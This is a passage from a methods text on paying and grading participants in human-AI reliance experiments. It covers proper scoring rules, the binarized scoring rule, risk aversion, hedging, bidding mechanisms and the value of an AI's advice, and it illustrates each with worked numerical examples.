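$$S(r, \theta) = 1 - |\theta - r|$$

At a belief of 70%, the expected score is now 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), or 0.3 + 0.4*r*. This rises with *r*, so a report of 100% earns 0.70 on average, while an honest report of 70% earns 0.58. At any belief below 50%, the best report is 0%. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) uses this rule as an example of an improper one. Researchers who paid by it might see many reports of 0% and 100% and conclude that participants were overconfident, when the participants had just worked out how to earn the most money. Hullman and colleagues call this "deviation by design".

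The absolute rule and the Brier rule differ in what they pay for dishonest reports, so checking what honest participants would earn doesn't expose the absolute rule's flaw. At every belief, an honest participant loses exactly twice as much on average under the absolute rule as under the Brier rule, so both rules rank honest participants in the same order.

The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the participant gave to what actually happened, which is ln *r* for a late flight and ln(1 − *r*) for a punctual one. The slope of the expected score is

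$$\frac{p}{r} - \frac{1-p}{1-r} = \frac{p - r}{r(1-r)}$$

This has the same sign as *p* − *r*, so the best report is again *p*. But the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. If the flight leaves on time, these are the penalties for having predicted a delay:

| Reported chance of delay | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
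| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The logarithmic rule sets an infinite penalty for a wrong answer given with complete certainty, and no experiment can charge a participant that much. Researchers therefore have to forbid reports of 0% and 100% or cap the penalty, but a cap gives people who are nearly certain a reason to claim complete certainty. The rule is also harsh on people who are wrong after moving a slider to 100% to mean only that they are very sure, as participants in the age-guessing experiment may have done.

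### One belief under two sets of costs

An honest probability lets researchers work out what the participant should choose under any error costs. Suppose the information on the screen supports a 40% chance of a delay, but she reports 30%. Under the flight payoffs, booking a late flight is 1.8 times as bad as passing up a punctual one. The second column assumes that it is three times as bad:

| | Flight payoffs | Three times as bad |
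|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 36% | 25% |
| Best choice at her reported 30% | book | refuse |
| Best choice at the correct 40% | refuse | refuse |
| Expected loss from her misjudgment | 0.12 | none |

Her answer is ten points too low in both columns. It would lead her to the wrong choice under the flight payoffs but not at the higher cost ratio. The researchers could have paid her by the Brier rule and filled in both columns afterwards.

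This resolves the conflict between paying by one rule and grading by another. If the participant who refused 40 flights to protect her pay had reported a 35% chance of delay for each flight, researchers grading by accuracy could have seen that her probabilities were right and that they led to the best choice under either rule.

Researchers still have to specify error costs before they can say whether a participant followed the AI, because the same belief can imply accepting the AI's prediction at one cost ratio and overriding it at another. A reliance level computed from reported probabilities therefore depends on the cost ratio used.

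A proper rule also does not supply missing information. An honest participant who has no idea how often flights run late will report a guess. The rule rewards honesty only under certain conditions. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that the usual argument assumes the participant has no personal stake in the outcome and, for ordinary money payments, is not risk-averse. She must also understand the rule, or at least believe that reporting honestly is best for her.

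### Turning a decision payoff into a proper rule

Researchers can make a proper rule out of any decision problem by asking for a probability and then choosing on the participant's behalf. They take her report, find the action that would be best if the report were correct, and give her the payoff from that action:

$$\hat{S}(r, \theta) = S(a^{*}(r), \theta)$$

Here *a*\*(*r*) is the best action at probability *r*. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives a short proof that the resulting scoring rule is always proper. If the participant believes *p* and reports *p*, the researchers take the action with the highest expected payoff at *p*. Any other report leads them to take an action whose expected payoff at *p* is no higher, so she can't gain by misreporting.

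Applied to the flight payoffs, the construction gives a rule with only two possible rows of scores:

| Report | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| Below 36% (researchers book) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Above 36% (researchers refuse) | −0.5 | 0.8 |

A participant who believes that the chance is 40% expects a payoff of 0.02 from any report above 36% and −0.10 from any report below it. No report has a higher expected payoff than her honest one, so the rule is proper. But reports of 37%, 40% and 99% all have the same expected payoff, so it isn't strictly proper. Researchers can infer from her report which side of 36% her belief is on, but they could have learned that by asking her whether she would book.

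Brehmer and Gneiting apply the same repair to the absolute-error rule. Under that rule, a participant does best to report 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to her belief. If the researchers make that substitution for her, she gets one point for being on the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise, which is ordinary accuracy. They therefore reject the claim, made on blogs, that accuracy is an improper measure, but agree that it has serious limitations because it isn't strictly proper.

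The distinction matters for experiments that pay for correct answers and also ask how confident participants are. If pay depends only on whether the participant favored the correct answer, reports of 51% and 99% earn the same amount. Participants may well report sincerely, but the payment gives them no reason to be precise. Researchers who want to re-grade beliefs under different penalties for errors need a strictly proper rule.

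### Proper rules as averages over cost ratios

The flight rule above has a single threshold, set by a single cost ratio. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event, including strictly proper rules such as Brier's, is a weighted average of threshold rules with different cost ratios. Schervish (1989) connected the scoring of probabilities to simple two-way decisions in this way in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, and Gneiting and Raftery restate his theorem.

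A crowd of travellers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100% can illustrate how this works for the Brier rule. Each traveller sees the participant's report, refuses the flight if the reported probability that it will be late is above their threshold, and books it otherwise. A traveller with threshold *t* loses 1 − *t* by booking a late flight and *t* by refusing a punctual one.

Suppose the participant reports 30% and the flight is late. Travellers with thresholds above 30% have booked it, and the average loss over the whole crowd is 0.245. The Brier penalty is 0.7², or 0.49, which is exactly twice as much. The same holds for every report *r*:

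$$\text{late: } 2\int_r^1 (1-t)\,dt = (1-r)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{on time: } 2\int_0^r t\,dt = r^2$$

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) carries out this calculation and shows that a different weighting produces the logarithmic rule.

So researchers who grade by the Brier rule are still choosing how bad each error is, because the rule gives every threshold equal weight. Half of the weight goes to travellers who mind missing a punctual flight more than catching a late one. A third goes to travellers who consider neither mistake more than twice as bad as the other. Only 5% goes to thresholds below 5%, where the radiologist in the earlier example would start to recall patients. In an experiment on cancer screening, researchers may not want an average dominated by people who would recall patients only at much higher risks.

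A rule is strictly proper when it gives some weight to every interval of thresholds, however narrow. If a rule gave no weight to thresholds between 40% and 60%, nobody in the crowd would act differently on a report of 45% than on one of 55%, so both reports would earn the same score. The flight rule is not strictly proper because it puts all its weight at 36%.

The statistician Leonard Savage described proper rules in another way in 1971. Under a proper rule, the curve of an honest participant's expected score against her belief is convex, meaning that it may bend upwards but never downwards. If a participant reports *r* when her true belief is *p*, her expected score is the height at *p* of a straight line that touches the curve at *r* and never rises above it. Under the Brier rule, the curve is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), and a dishonest report lowers her expected score by the gap between the curve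 and the line, which is (*p* − *r*)². Under the flight rule, the curve consists of two straight lines that meet at 36%. All reports on the same side of 36% share one line, so switching between them does not change her expected score.

### Choosing among proper rules

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but they disagree about how bad the other reports are. The logarithmic rule weights each threshold by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Compare two participants who misjudge different flights:

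| | True chance of delay | Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 50% | 40% | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| Second participant | 8% | 1% | 0.0049 | 0.099 |

Under the Brier rule, the first participant's mistake was about twice as bad as the second's, but under the logarithmic rule, the second's was nearly five times as bad as the first's. The first report would mislead only travellers with thresholds between 40% and 50%, for whom a late flight is at most 1.5 times as bad as missing a punctual one. The second would mislead those for whom a late flight is between 11.5 and 99 times as bad as missing a punctual one.

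Such disagreements arise with real forecasts too. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports a case in which the Brier and logarithmic rules rank two forecasting methods in opposite orders, and finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule in general. In an experiment comparing two AI displays, the choice of rule could likewise determine which display scores better.

Knowing something about the error costs does give a reason to prefer one rule. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes unequal weights for medical predictions when researchers know roughly which cost ratios apply. A convenient family of weights, which *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses to score predictions of whether an AI agent will succeed, is proportional to

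$$t^{\alpha - 1}(1-t)^{\beta - 1}$$

Setting both α and β to 1 gives the Brier rule. Making α smaller than β moves weight towards low thresholds, which suits screening for a dangerous disease. The rule stays strictly proper because every threshold keeps some weight. Researchers can pay participants by the plain Brier rule, as long as participants report honestly, and use the reweighted rule only for grading.

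The payment rule can still affect how hard participants work. Under every proper rule, someone who ignores the screen and reports the base rate is reporting honestly. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper rule that gives the strongest incentive to find out more. In their model, a forecaster either reports the prior or makes an effort, learns something and reports the posterior. Among proper rules with scores between 0 and 1, they look for the one under which effort raises the expected score the most. Without those limits, researchers could strengthen the incentive indefinitely by scaling up every payment.

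For a single yes-or-no event, the best rule has a V-shaped curve with its point at the prior. In the earlier example of 100 flights, 20% were late and the AI's prediction was the only signal. One V-shaped rule for this example pays $1 for a report above 20% if the flight is late and $0.25 for a report below 20% if it is on time. A participant who ignores the AI earns an average of 20 cents per flight, whichever side she reports, while one who uses its predictions earns 27.5 cents. Under a Brier rule with a maximum of $1, using the AI raises average earnings only from 84 cents to 85.7. The AI's prediction is therefore worth more than four times as much to the participant under the V-shaped rule, which costs the researchers about a third as much as the Brier rule.

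However, this rule reveals only whether her belief is above or below 20%. Li and colleagues observe that adding a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes the combination strictly proper. That is enough for their purposes, but such a small amount gives participants in an experiment little incentive to report precisely. An equal-weight average of this rule and the Brier rule is a compromise. Using the AI is then worth 4.6 cents per flight, and a small misreport that stays on the same side of 20% costs half as much as under the Brier rule alone.

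The gap between the rules is widest when the signals are weak. Suppose the advice moves a prior of 50% to either 51% or 49%. Using the advice adds 0.01 to the expected score under the V-shaped rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule. Li and colleagues show that the Brier rule can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule for a known prior. But when the designer doesn't know the prior, the Brier rule's worst-case performance is within a constant factor of the best that any rule could guarantee. Experimenters usually know the prior because they choose the trials, but the V-shaped rule works as intended only if participants also know the prior.

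Other rules can be better under different assumptions about the designer's knowledge or the forecaster's work. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic rule best encourages learning in some settings and the logarithmic rule in others. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) shows that when people gather information over time, moving the point of the V away from the prior can keep them working longer. A participant who repeatedly decides whether to keep studying an explanation is closer to that model than to one in which effort is chosen once.

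### What a probability leaves out

When researchers turn a reported probability into a choice, they assume that the participant would pick the best action for her belief, but people don't always do so. Someone might correctly judge the chance of a delay to be 40%, know the payoffs and still book the flight, even though booking has the lower expected payoff. Hullman and colleagues call this *optimization loss*, which includes losses from slips of attention and from failures to work out which action scores best. A study that collects only probabilities would record this participant's answer as correct and miss her mistake.

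Collecting only choices also hides whether a participant's mistake is in the belief or in the choice based on it. Suppose a second participant also books the flight, but she thinks the chance of a delay is 30%. Her choice fits her belief, but the belief is wrong. Both participants lose 0.12 on average and would look identical in a study of bookings. Teaching people how to read the AI's predictions might help the second participant, but it would do little for the first, who has already read them correctly.

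A study of decisions may therefore need to ask for both probabilities and choices, as one experiment on re-arrest predictions did. Hullman and colleagues recommend eliciting beliefs instead of choices or alongside them. A mismatch between the two doesn't prove that the choice was bad, because people may fail to express what they had in mind on a probability scale. A participant who reports a 40% chance of delay and books may have meant "probably on time" and never settled on a number. Asking for a number may also make her think more carefully about the chance of a delay than she would when booking normally. Researchers can check for this by asking a randomly chosen group for choices alone and comparing how often that group follows the AI with how often the group asked for both does.

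## Paying participants so that honest answers are best

Economists call a payment scheme incentive compatible if a participant does best by answering truthfully. A strictly proper scoring rule has this property for someone who only wants the highest average score. Many experiments pay in other ways, and some bonuses reward participants for giving answers they think are wrong.

### What common bonuses reward

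Flat payment rewards finishing quickly. A participant who cares only about money and time should accept every recommendation without reading it if that is the fastest way to finish the study.

Paying participants for each correct answer rewards them for choosing the likelier answer on every trial. This suits a study that grades them by accuracy, because participants and researchers then have the same goal.

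A bonus for reaching an accuracy cut-off can reward participants for giving answers they think are less likely to be right. Suppose participants judge 20 cases with an AI's help. They know that the AI is right on exactly 15 of them but not which 15, so the AI's answer is their best guess on every case. The researchers offer $5 to anyone who gets at least 16 right. A participant who always follows the AI gets 15 right and never wins the bonus. If she rejects one recommendation at random, she has a 25% chance of rejecting a wrong one and getting 16 right. Otherwise she gets 14. Her expected score falls from 15 to 14.5, but her expected bonus rises from $0 to $1.25. In the data, rejecting that recommendation would look like underreliance.

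An easier cut-off creates the opposite problem. If 13 right answers are enough, she can follow the AI, make two careless mistakes and still be sure of her $5.

Prizes for top scorers also encourage gambling. Suppose ten people do the same task for a $10 prize, which they share if they tie. If all ten follow the AI, each gets $1. If nine follow it and one rejects a recommendation at random, that person has a 25% chance of winning the whole prize, so she wins $2.50 on average. She benefits from rejecting good advice because everyone else is following it.

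### Risk aversion under a quadratic payment

Strictly proper scoring rules can also fail to make honest answers best when researchers convert scores into money, because a risk-averse person will accept a slightly lower average payment in exchange for a more predictable one.

Suppose researchers pay $1 times the Brier score, and a participant believes that the chance of a delay is 80%. Suppose also that her satisfaction with a payment grows with its square root, a common way to model risk aversion. An honest report compares with a more cautious one as follows:

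| Report | Pay if late | Pay if on time | Average pay | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.96 | $0.36 | $0.840 | 0.904 |
| 74% | $0.93 | $0.45 | $0.836 | 0.907 |

Her best report is about 74%. Reporting this costs her less than half a cent on average and narrows the gap between the two possible payments from 60 cents to 48.

Risk aversion pulls reports towards 50%, where the payment is the same whatever happens. This can move a report across a decision threshold. If the same participant believes the chance of a delay is 33%, she does best to report 37%. Under the flight payoffs, her belief means she should book, but her report implies she should refuse.

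### Paying in chances of a prize

In Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, the solution is to pay participants in chances of winning a fixed prize. With a prize of $8, the rule works like this for a yes-or-no event:

1. The participant reports a probability *r*.
2. The researchers observe the outcome and calculate the squared error, which is (1 − *r*)² if the event happened and *r*² if it didn't.
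3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1.
4. The participant wins $8 if the error is smaller than the random number, and nothing otherwise.

The chance that the random number exceeds the error is one minus the error, so her chance of winning equals her Brier score. If she believes the flight has an 80% chance of being late and reports 80%, she has a 96% chance of winning if it is late and a 36% chance if it is on time. Her overall chance is 84%, and any other report would lower it. She gets either $8 or nothing, and her report affects only her chance of getting the $8, so a higher chance is better for her however risk-averse she is.

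Hossain and Okui found that participants' reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic rule. Tsakas notes that the rule still depends on the participant having no personal stake in whether the flight is late.

Even with a fixed prize, risk aversion still affects the decision to make an effort. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives an example in which information raises the chance of winning a prize of 1 from 50% to 75%. Someone indifferent to risk would pay up to 0.25 for the information, and a moderately risk-averse person up to about 0.26.

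### What happened when researchers explained the rule

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule makes people report honestly in practice. In each of ten rounds, undergraduates in Pittsburgh learned the chance that a randomly selected urn was the red one, such as 8 in 10, and then reported how likely they thought that was. They only had to repeat the number on the screen to answer correctly.

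All participants read that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning $8. The experimenters varied what else they learned about the payment, with about 60 people in each group. Danz and colleagues counted any report that differed from the stated chance as false:

| Information about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the stated chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
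| Only that accuracy is best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a description of how the computer decides who wins | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Also the chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Also a calculator that combines those chances | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Another group was told at the start only that accurate reporting was best, and saw their chances of winning after each round. Their share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

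*Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the published article, reported error rates above 40% and found that only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. The published article confirms both figures for the group that saw the chances without a calculator. Of the participants who received only the assurance, 50% were truthful in every round.

In the group that saw the chances, false reports mostly moved towards 50%, probably because the numbers on the screen made the possible gain look larger than the possible loss. When the stated chance of red is 80%, lowering the report to 70% reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The overall chance of winning still falls from 84% to 83%, because blue comes up only one time in five. Some participants wrote afterwards that they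 had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize either way.

The calculator showed the overall chance, and false reports no longer leaned towards 50%, but they were still common. Danz and colleagues use the differences between groups to roughly attribute 38% of the false reports to the task itself, 25% to difficulty in combining the chances, and 37% to some other feature of the incentives. Participants' measured risk aversion didn't predict who misreported.

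In a separate test, 162 people chose among the same pairs of chances without being asked for a belief. Most failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, so the wording of the belief question was probably not the only cause of the problem. The quadratic rule had a similar problem. Under that rule, 39.2% of reports were false when participants saw the incentives, compared with 25.6% when they didn't.

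Participants in the main experiment also revised their reports after seeing balls drawn from the urn, which is closer to what people do with an AI's advice. When the correct answer was between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%, participants who had seen the chances of winning reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, while those given only the assurance did so in 2.9%.

Such a bias can hide differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a study of gender and competition in which participants estimated their chance of ranking first in a group of four. When participants had no numerical information about the payment, women's estimates were about 15 points lower than those of men who had performed equally well. The gap was about 4 points and no longer statistically significant when participants had that information.

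A reliance study could miss a difference between two AI displays in the same way. In the urn experiment, reports moved about 15% of the way towards 50% when the stated chance was 30% or 70%, and 29% when it was 20% or 80%. Suppose one display leads people to believe that an AI has a 70% chance of being right, and another leads them to believe the chance is 80%. The same bias would turn these beliefs into reports of about 67% and 71%, shrinking the difference from ten points to about four.

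In a 2025 replication report, Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards 50%. This checks the analysis but doesn't show that the result would recur with other people. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment and planned for 140 participants, but only eight took part. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed the wider literature, including tests of how people behave within a payment scheme and of whether they choose its supposedly best option. They concluded that the most popular ways of paying participants to report their beliefs discourage honest reports.

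### Whether participants need to see the formula

These results appear to conflict with the advice to specify the decision problem fully. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), an earlier version of their 2025 paper, recommends giving participants a scoring rule. But Danz and colleagues got more accurate reports by giving participants less information about the rule.

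The conflict is mostly avoidable when participants report probabilities. Hullman and colleagues' criterion is that a rational participant could work out the best answer from what the researchers provided. If the researchers truthfully tell her that honest reporting gives her the best chance of winning, she knows to report what she believes. She doesn't need to know which strictly proper rule they use, because honest reporting is best under all of them. She still needs enough information about the flights and the AI to form a belief.

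Experimenters who want to disclose the complete rule can describe it using two random numbers between 0 and 1, as Danz and colleagues did for one group. The participant wins if the event happens and her report is above the smaller number, or if it doesn't happen and her report is below the larger one. This gives exactly the same chances of winning as the binarized rule. Participants could in principle use this description to calculate their chance of winning for any report, but the rate of false reports was not significantly higher than with the assurance alone.

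Most participants probably didn't do that calculation, and Danz and colleagues doubt that they understood the incentives. The criterion doesn't require participants to understand them. But if participants are honest because they trust the researchers' assurance, the payment formula isn't what makes them honest. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this because the incentives themselves are supposed to encourage accuracy.

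The assurance must also be true. Researchers who use a quadratic payment can't promise every participant that honesty is in her interest, because it isn't for someone who is risk-averse. Under the binarized rule, they can promise that honesty gives her the best chance of winning. They can also make the formula available on request, as Kovach and colleagues did at the end of their experiment on guessing ages. When Danz and colleagues offered the formula to the 60 participants who had received only the assurance, one person asked for it.

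An assurance can't replace the scoring rule when participants make choices, because the best choice depends on how bad each mistake is.

Danz and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, which is to find out only whether a belief lies above a cut-off that matters for the study. For the flight payoffs, researchers could offer a choice between $8 if the flight is late and a 36% chance of $8. A participant who believes that the chance of delay is 60% would lower her chance of winning by 24 percentage points if she chose the second option. Under the binarized rule, reporting 36% instead of 60% would lower it by only about 6 points. Participants therefore lose more by making a mistake on the simpler question, but the answer is informative for only one ratio of error costs.

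### Paying for a choice and a belief

Paying participants for both a choice and a probability creates a further problem. Suppose a participant follows an AI's prediction that a flight will be on time, which earns her $1 if the prediction is right. She can earn up to another $1 under the quadratic rule by reporting the chance of a delay, which she believes is 30%. She earns nothing for her choice if the flight is late, so she can insure against that by reporting a higher chance of delay. With the square-root preferences from the earlier example, her best report is about 42%, compared with about 35% if the researchers paid only for the report. The extra seven points come from *hedging*, or using one bet to offset another, but the researchers may mistake them for distrust of the AI.

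The binarized rule doesn't solve this, because her bet on the flight makes the prize worth more to her when the flight is late. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, cite experimental evidence that some people do use such opportunities to hedge.

The usual remedy is to pay for one randomly selected answer. The participant is then never paid for both her choice and her report, so she can't use one to hedge against the other. Paying for one answer also prevents hedging between trials. If every case counted, someone unsure whether an AI is any good might follow it on half of them to avoid a very low total. When only one case counts, splitting her answers this way doesn't make her payment safer.

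Random selection works if the questions are fixed in advance. Pęski and Stewart show that it can fail when the question about beliefs depends on the participant's own choice. Imagine a diagnosis task with three diseases, where a participant thinks that a patient has either a cold or influenza, with equal probability, and certainly not dengue. A coin toss determines whether the researchers pay $1 for a correct diagnosis or up to $3, under the quadratic rule, for her reported chance that the diagnosis is correct. Her options include:

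| Diagnosis | Reported chance of being right | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 50% | $1.375 |
| Dengue | 0% | $1.50 |

She earns more by giving a diagnosis she knows is wrong and then honestly reporting that it is wrong. If an AI had suggested a cold, the researchers would record that she rejected its advice.

In this example, reducing the maximum payment for the report to $1 makes "cold" the better choice again. For some other questions, no payment works. Pęski and Stewart show that when researchers pay for each correct answer on a test, they can't also reward honest reports of the chance that the score exceeds a cut-off without distorting some answers. Even a tiny extra payment can change which answer is better for the participant when two seem almost equally likely to be correct. Researchers can instead ask what score she expects, because the answers that maximize her expected score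 are the ones they already want her to give.

Many reliance studies can avoid the problem by asking about the state directly. In the flight task, "How likely is this flight to be late?" has the same correct answer whether or not the participant books. In the diagnosis task, researchers could ask for the probability of each disease. They can then randomly pick either the choice or the probabilities to pay for, and truthfully tell participants to treat each question separately.

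### Bidding for an AI's help

Researchers can also measure reliance by how much people will pay to use an AI. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism makes honest bids pay best. The participant states the most she would pay, and then a computer draws a random price. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she pays that price and uses the AI. Otherwise she pays nothing and doesn't get to use it.

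Her bid determines whether she buys, but not what she pays. Suppose a successful result earns 50 cents and she thinks the AI will succeed 70% of the time, so using it is worth 35 cents to her on average. If she bids 27 cents, she misses a good deal whenever the price falls between 27 and 35 cents. If she bids 45, she may pay more than the AI is worth to her. With prices spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents, bidding 27 costs her about 0.6 cents on average and bidding 45 costs her 1 cent, so small misreports cost very little, as they do under the binarized rule.

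People often misunderstand this mechanism. In experiments published in 2014, the economists Timothy Cason and Charles Plott found that participants confused it with an auction in which the winner pays her own bid. In such an auction, bidding 35 cents for something worth 35 cents never makes a profit, and with the same spread of prices, the best bid would be 17.5 cents. A participant who made this mistake would appear to have very little confidence in the AI, even if she judged its accuracy correctly.

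Anthis and colleagues used the mechanism in their 2026 study of diagram-making and found that bids fell as participants saw the AI make more errors. Participants paid from an equal starting balance and didn't see the results of their own prompts until the end, so earlier wins and losses couldn't affect later bids. Average bids did not differ statistically significantly between people who had seen the AI fail on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen it fail on hard ones (25 cents).

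No participant in that study described being confused by the bidding, which is encouraging, but someone who has misread the rule may not feel confused. A question such as "If you bid 30 cents and the price is 10 cents, how much do you pay?" would be a better test of understanding. Misunderstanding matters less for comparing randomly assigned groups than for judging whether the bids were too low.

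Researchers can keep risk aversion from lowering the bids by asking for a probability instead of a price. The participant states the lowest chance of winning at which she would choose a lottery over a bet that the AI is right. A computer then draws the lottery's chance of winning at random. If it is higher than the number she stated, she plays the lottery. Otherwise, she wins the same prize if the AI is right. Her best answer is the probability she assigns to the AI being right.

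*Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) compared this version with the binarized rule and a flat fee, and found it the hardest of the three to understand. When participants had been given the probabilities, average accuracy was the same under all three. A later paper by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the lottery method and the binarized rule with asking people for their beliefs without paying for accuracy. According to their research centre's summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, neither scheme improved average accuracy, and the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors. People with good numerical skills made smaller errors with the lottery method, but not with the binarized rule.

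A review by Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, likewise found that unpaid questions seem to do as well as complicated payment schemes, although Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which payment improved reports. For a reliance study, a reasonable compromise is to pay for choices under stated error costs and ask for probabilities without paying for them. Participants then have no financial reason to misreport a belief, or to change a choice to earn more on the belief question. But they also have no financial reason to think hard about the probability, which may matter more when they must judge an AI's reliability than when they only repeat a number from the screen.

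## Whether the payoff gives a reason to use the advice

A payment scheme can pay participants most for honest answers and still give them almost no reason to look at the advice. Someone who makes the same choice on every trial may earn nearly as much as someone who studies each recommendation. Researchers can calculate the difference in expected earnings before they recruit anyone.

### What the information is worth

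Wu and colleagues calculate two scores for an ideal participant who knows the prior and makes no mistakes. The *rational baseline* is her best expected score without the signals, and the *rational benchmark* is her best expected score with them:

$$\text{baseline} = \max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,S(a,\theta) \qquad\quad \text{benchmark} = \sum_v \pi(v)\,\max_a \sum_\theta \pi(\theta \mid v)\,S(a,\theta)$$

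Here π(*v*) is the total probability of signal *v*. The baseline requires her to choose the same action for every trial, while the benchmark lets her pick the best action for each signal. The *value of information* is the benchmark minus the baseline. It can't be negative, because she can always ignore the signals, and it is zero unless some signal would change what she does.

In the earlier example of 100 flights, booking every flight scores 0.20 on average. Refusing the 30 flights for which the AI predicts a delay raises the average to 0.236. The predictions are therefore worth 0.036 per flight, or 3.6 cents if the scores are in dollars. They would be worth nothing if both errors lowered the score by the same amount, because booking every flight would then be the best choice even with the predictions. They would also be worth nothing if the pay were the same regardless of the score.

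The signal usually includes more than the AI's recommendation. A participant judging a used car also sees photographs and the mileage, so the whole screen could be valuable even if the recommendation adds little. For a study of reliance, the useful figure is the difference between the best attainable score with the recommendation and the best attainable score without it. Researchers can estimate this difference by treating the answers participants give before seeing the recommendation as a summary of everything else they saw.

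### From game money to real pay

Wu and colleagues apply the calculation to a 2021 experiment by Kale and colleagues on charts that show uncertainty. Participants managed a fantasy sports team and decided on each trial whether to spend $1 million of game money on a new player. A win paid $3.17 million. The team had a 50% chance of winning without the player. With the player, the chance took one of eight values, which participants could read from a chart of predicted scores. Hiring the player was the better choice when that chance was above about 81.5%.

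The eight values averaged 80.5%, so someone who never looked at the charts would earn about the same by always hiring as by never hiring. Wu and colleagues put the baseline at $1.57 million per trial and the benchmark at $1.77 million, so the charts were worth $0.20 million. They were worth this much partly because the average was close to the threshold. If the average had been 95%, the charts would rarely have changed the best choice.

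Participants started with $108 million and made 32 decisions. They received $1 of real money plus 8 cents for every million above 150. An ideal participant would finish as follows:

- Without the charts: 108 + 32 × 1.57 = 158.2 million, which pays $1.66
- With the charts: 108 + 32 × 1.77 = 164.6 million, which pays $2.17

Reading the charts perfectly was therefore worth 51 cents, about 31% of what she would have earned without them. Wu and colleagues consider this a reasonable incentive. Participants did use the charts, and their choices earned more than the baseline and came fairly close to the benchmark.

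Wu and colleagues are more critical of a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. Its participants saw predictions of when a bus would arrive and decided when to leave for the stop, 40 times, under one of three scoring rules. The last column below assumes that reading a display takes five seconds longer than giving the same answer every time:

| | Pay without the display | Pay with the display | Gain | Gain per hour of reading |
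|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy sports | $1.66 | $2.17 | $0.51 | $11.50 |
| Bus, first rule | $1.98 | $2.05 | $0.06 | $1.13 |
| Bus, second rule | $3.78 | $4.05 | $0.28 | $5.00 |
| Bus, third rule | $2.44 | $2.48 | $0.04 | $0.79 |

Wu and colleagues judge an incentive by the gain as a percentage of what participants could earn without the display. The gain per hour is closer to what a rational participant would consider, since she has to decide whether reading the display is worth the effort. Under the third bus rule, someone who cares only about money and time should pick one departure time and stick to it. If everyone did so, a good display and a bad one would produce the same results, and the researchers might conclude that design makes no difference. Better reasoning wouldn't solve this problem, because the participants who reason best would be the most likely to ignore the display.

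Many people try to perform well without being paid for it, so they may use the advice even when the value of information is low. But the researchers are then depending on a motive they haven't measured, which may vary from person to person.

The baseline also affects how to interpret a high score. Fernandes and colleagues reported that with one of their displays, about 80% of decisions scored above 90% of the optimum. Wu and colleagues calculate that someone who never looked at a display and always left at the best fixed time would average between 90% and 96% of the optimum, depending on the scoring rule. Only an average score above the baseline is evidence that participants got useful information from the display.

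Wu and colleagues suggest subtracting from the bonus an amount that almost everyone would earn anyway. This frees money for a higher rate of pay, and only the higher rate makes reading the display more valuable. Suppose researchers using the first bus rule paid only for points above 1,000 per trial and raised the rate so that a perfect reader still earned $2.05. Someone who ignored the display would earn $1.61, and reading it would be worth 43 cents instead of 6. If researchers also stop the bonus from going below zero, they need a cut-off that few people will fall below, because a participant near it has a reason to gamble.

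### Simulating a design before running it

Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating an experiment with ideal participants before running it. The researchers have to supply the data-generating model, the possible actions, the scoring rule, the conversion to money, and the number of participants and trials. Writing these down also shows them what the instructions need to explain. A simulation could then go like this:

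1. Draw a set of trials for each simulated participant.
2. Let one group choose using only the prior, and another using the prior and the signals. Further groups can follow the AI every time or make mistakes at a plausible rate.
3. Score the choices and convert the scores to pay.
4. Repeat the experiment thousands of times, recording the average scores, the spread of pay and how often the planned statistical test detects a difference.

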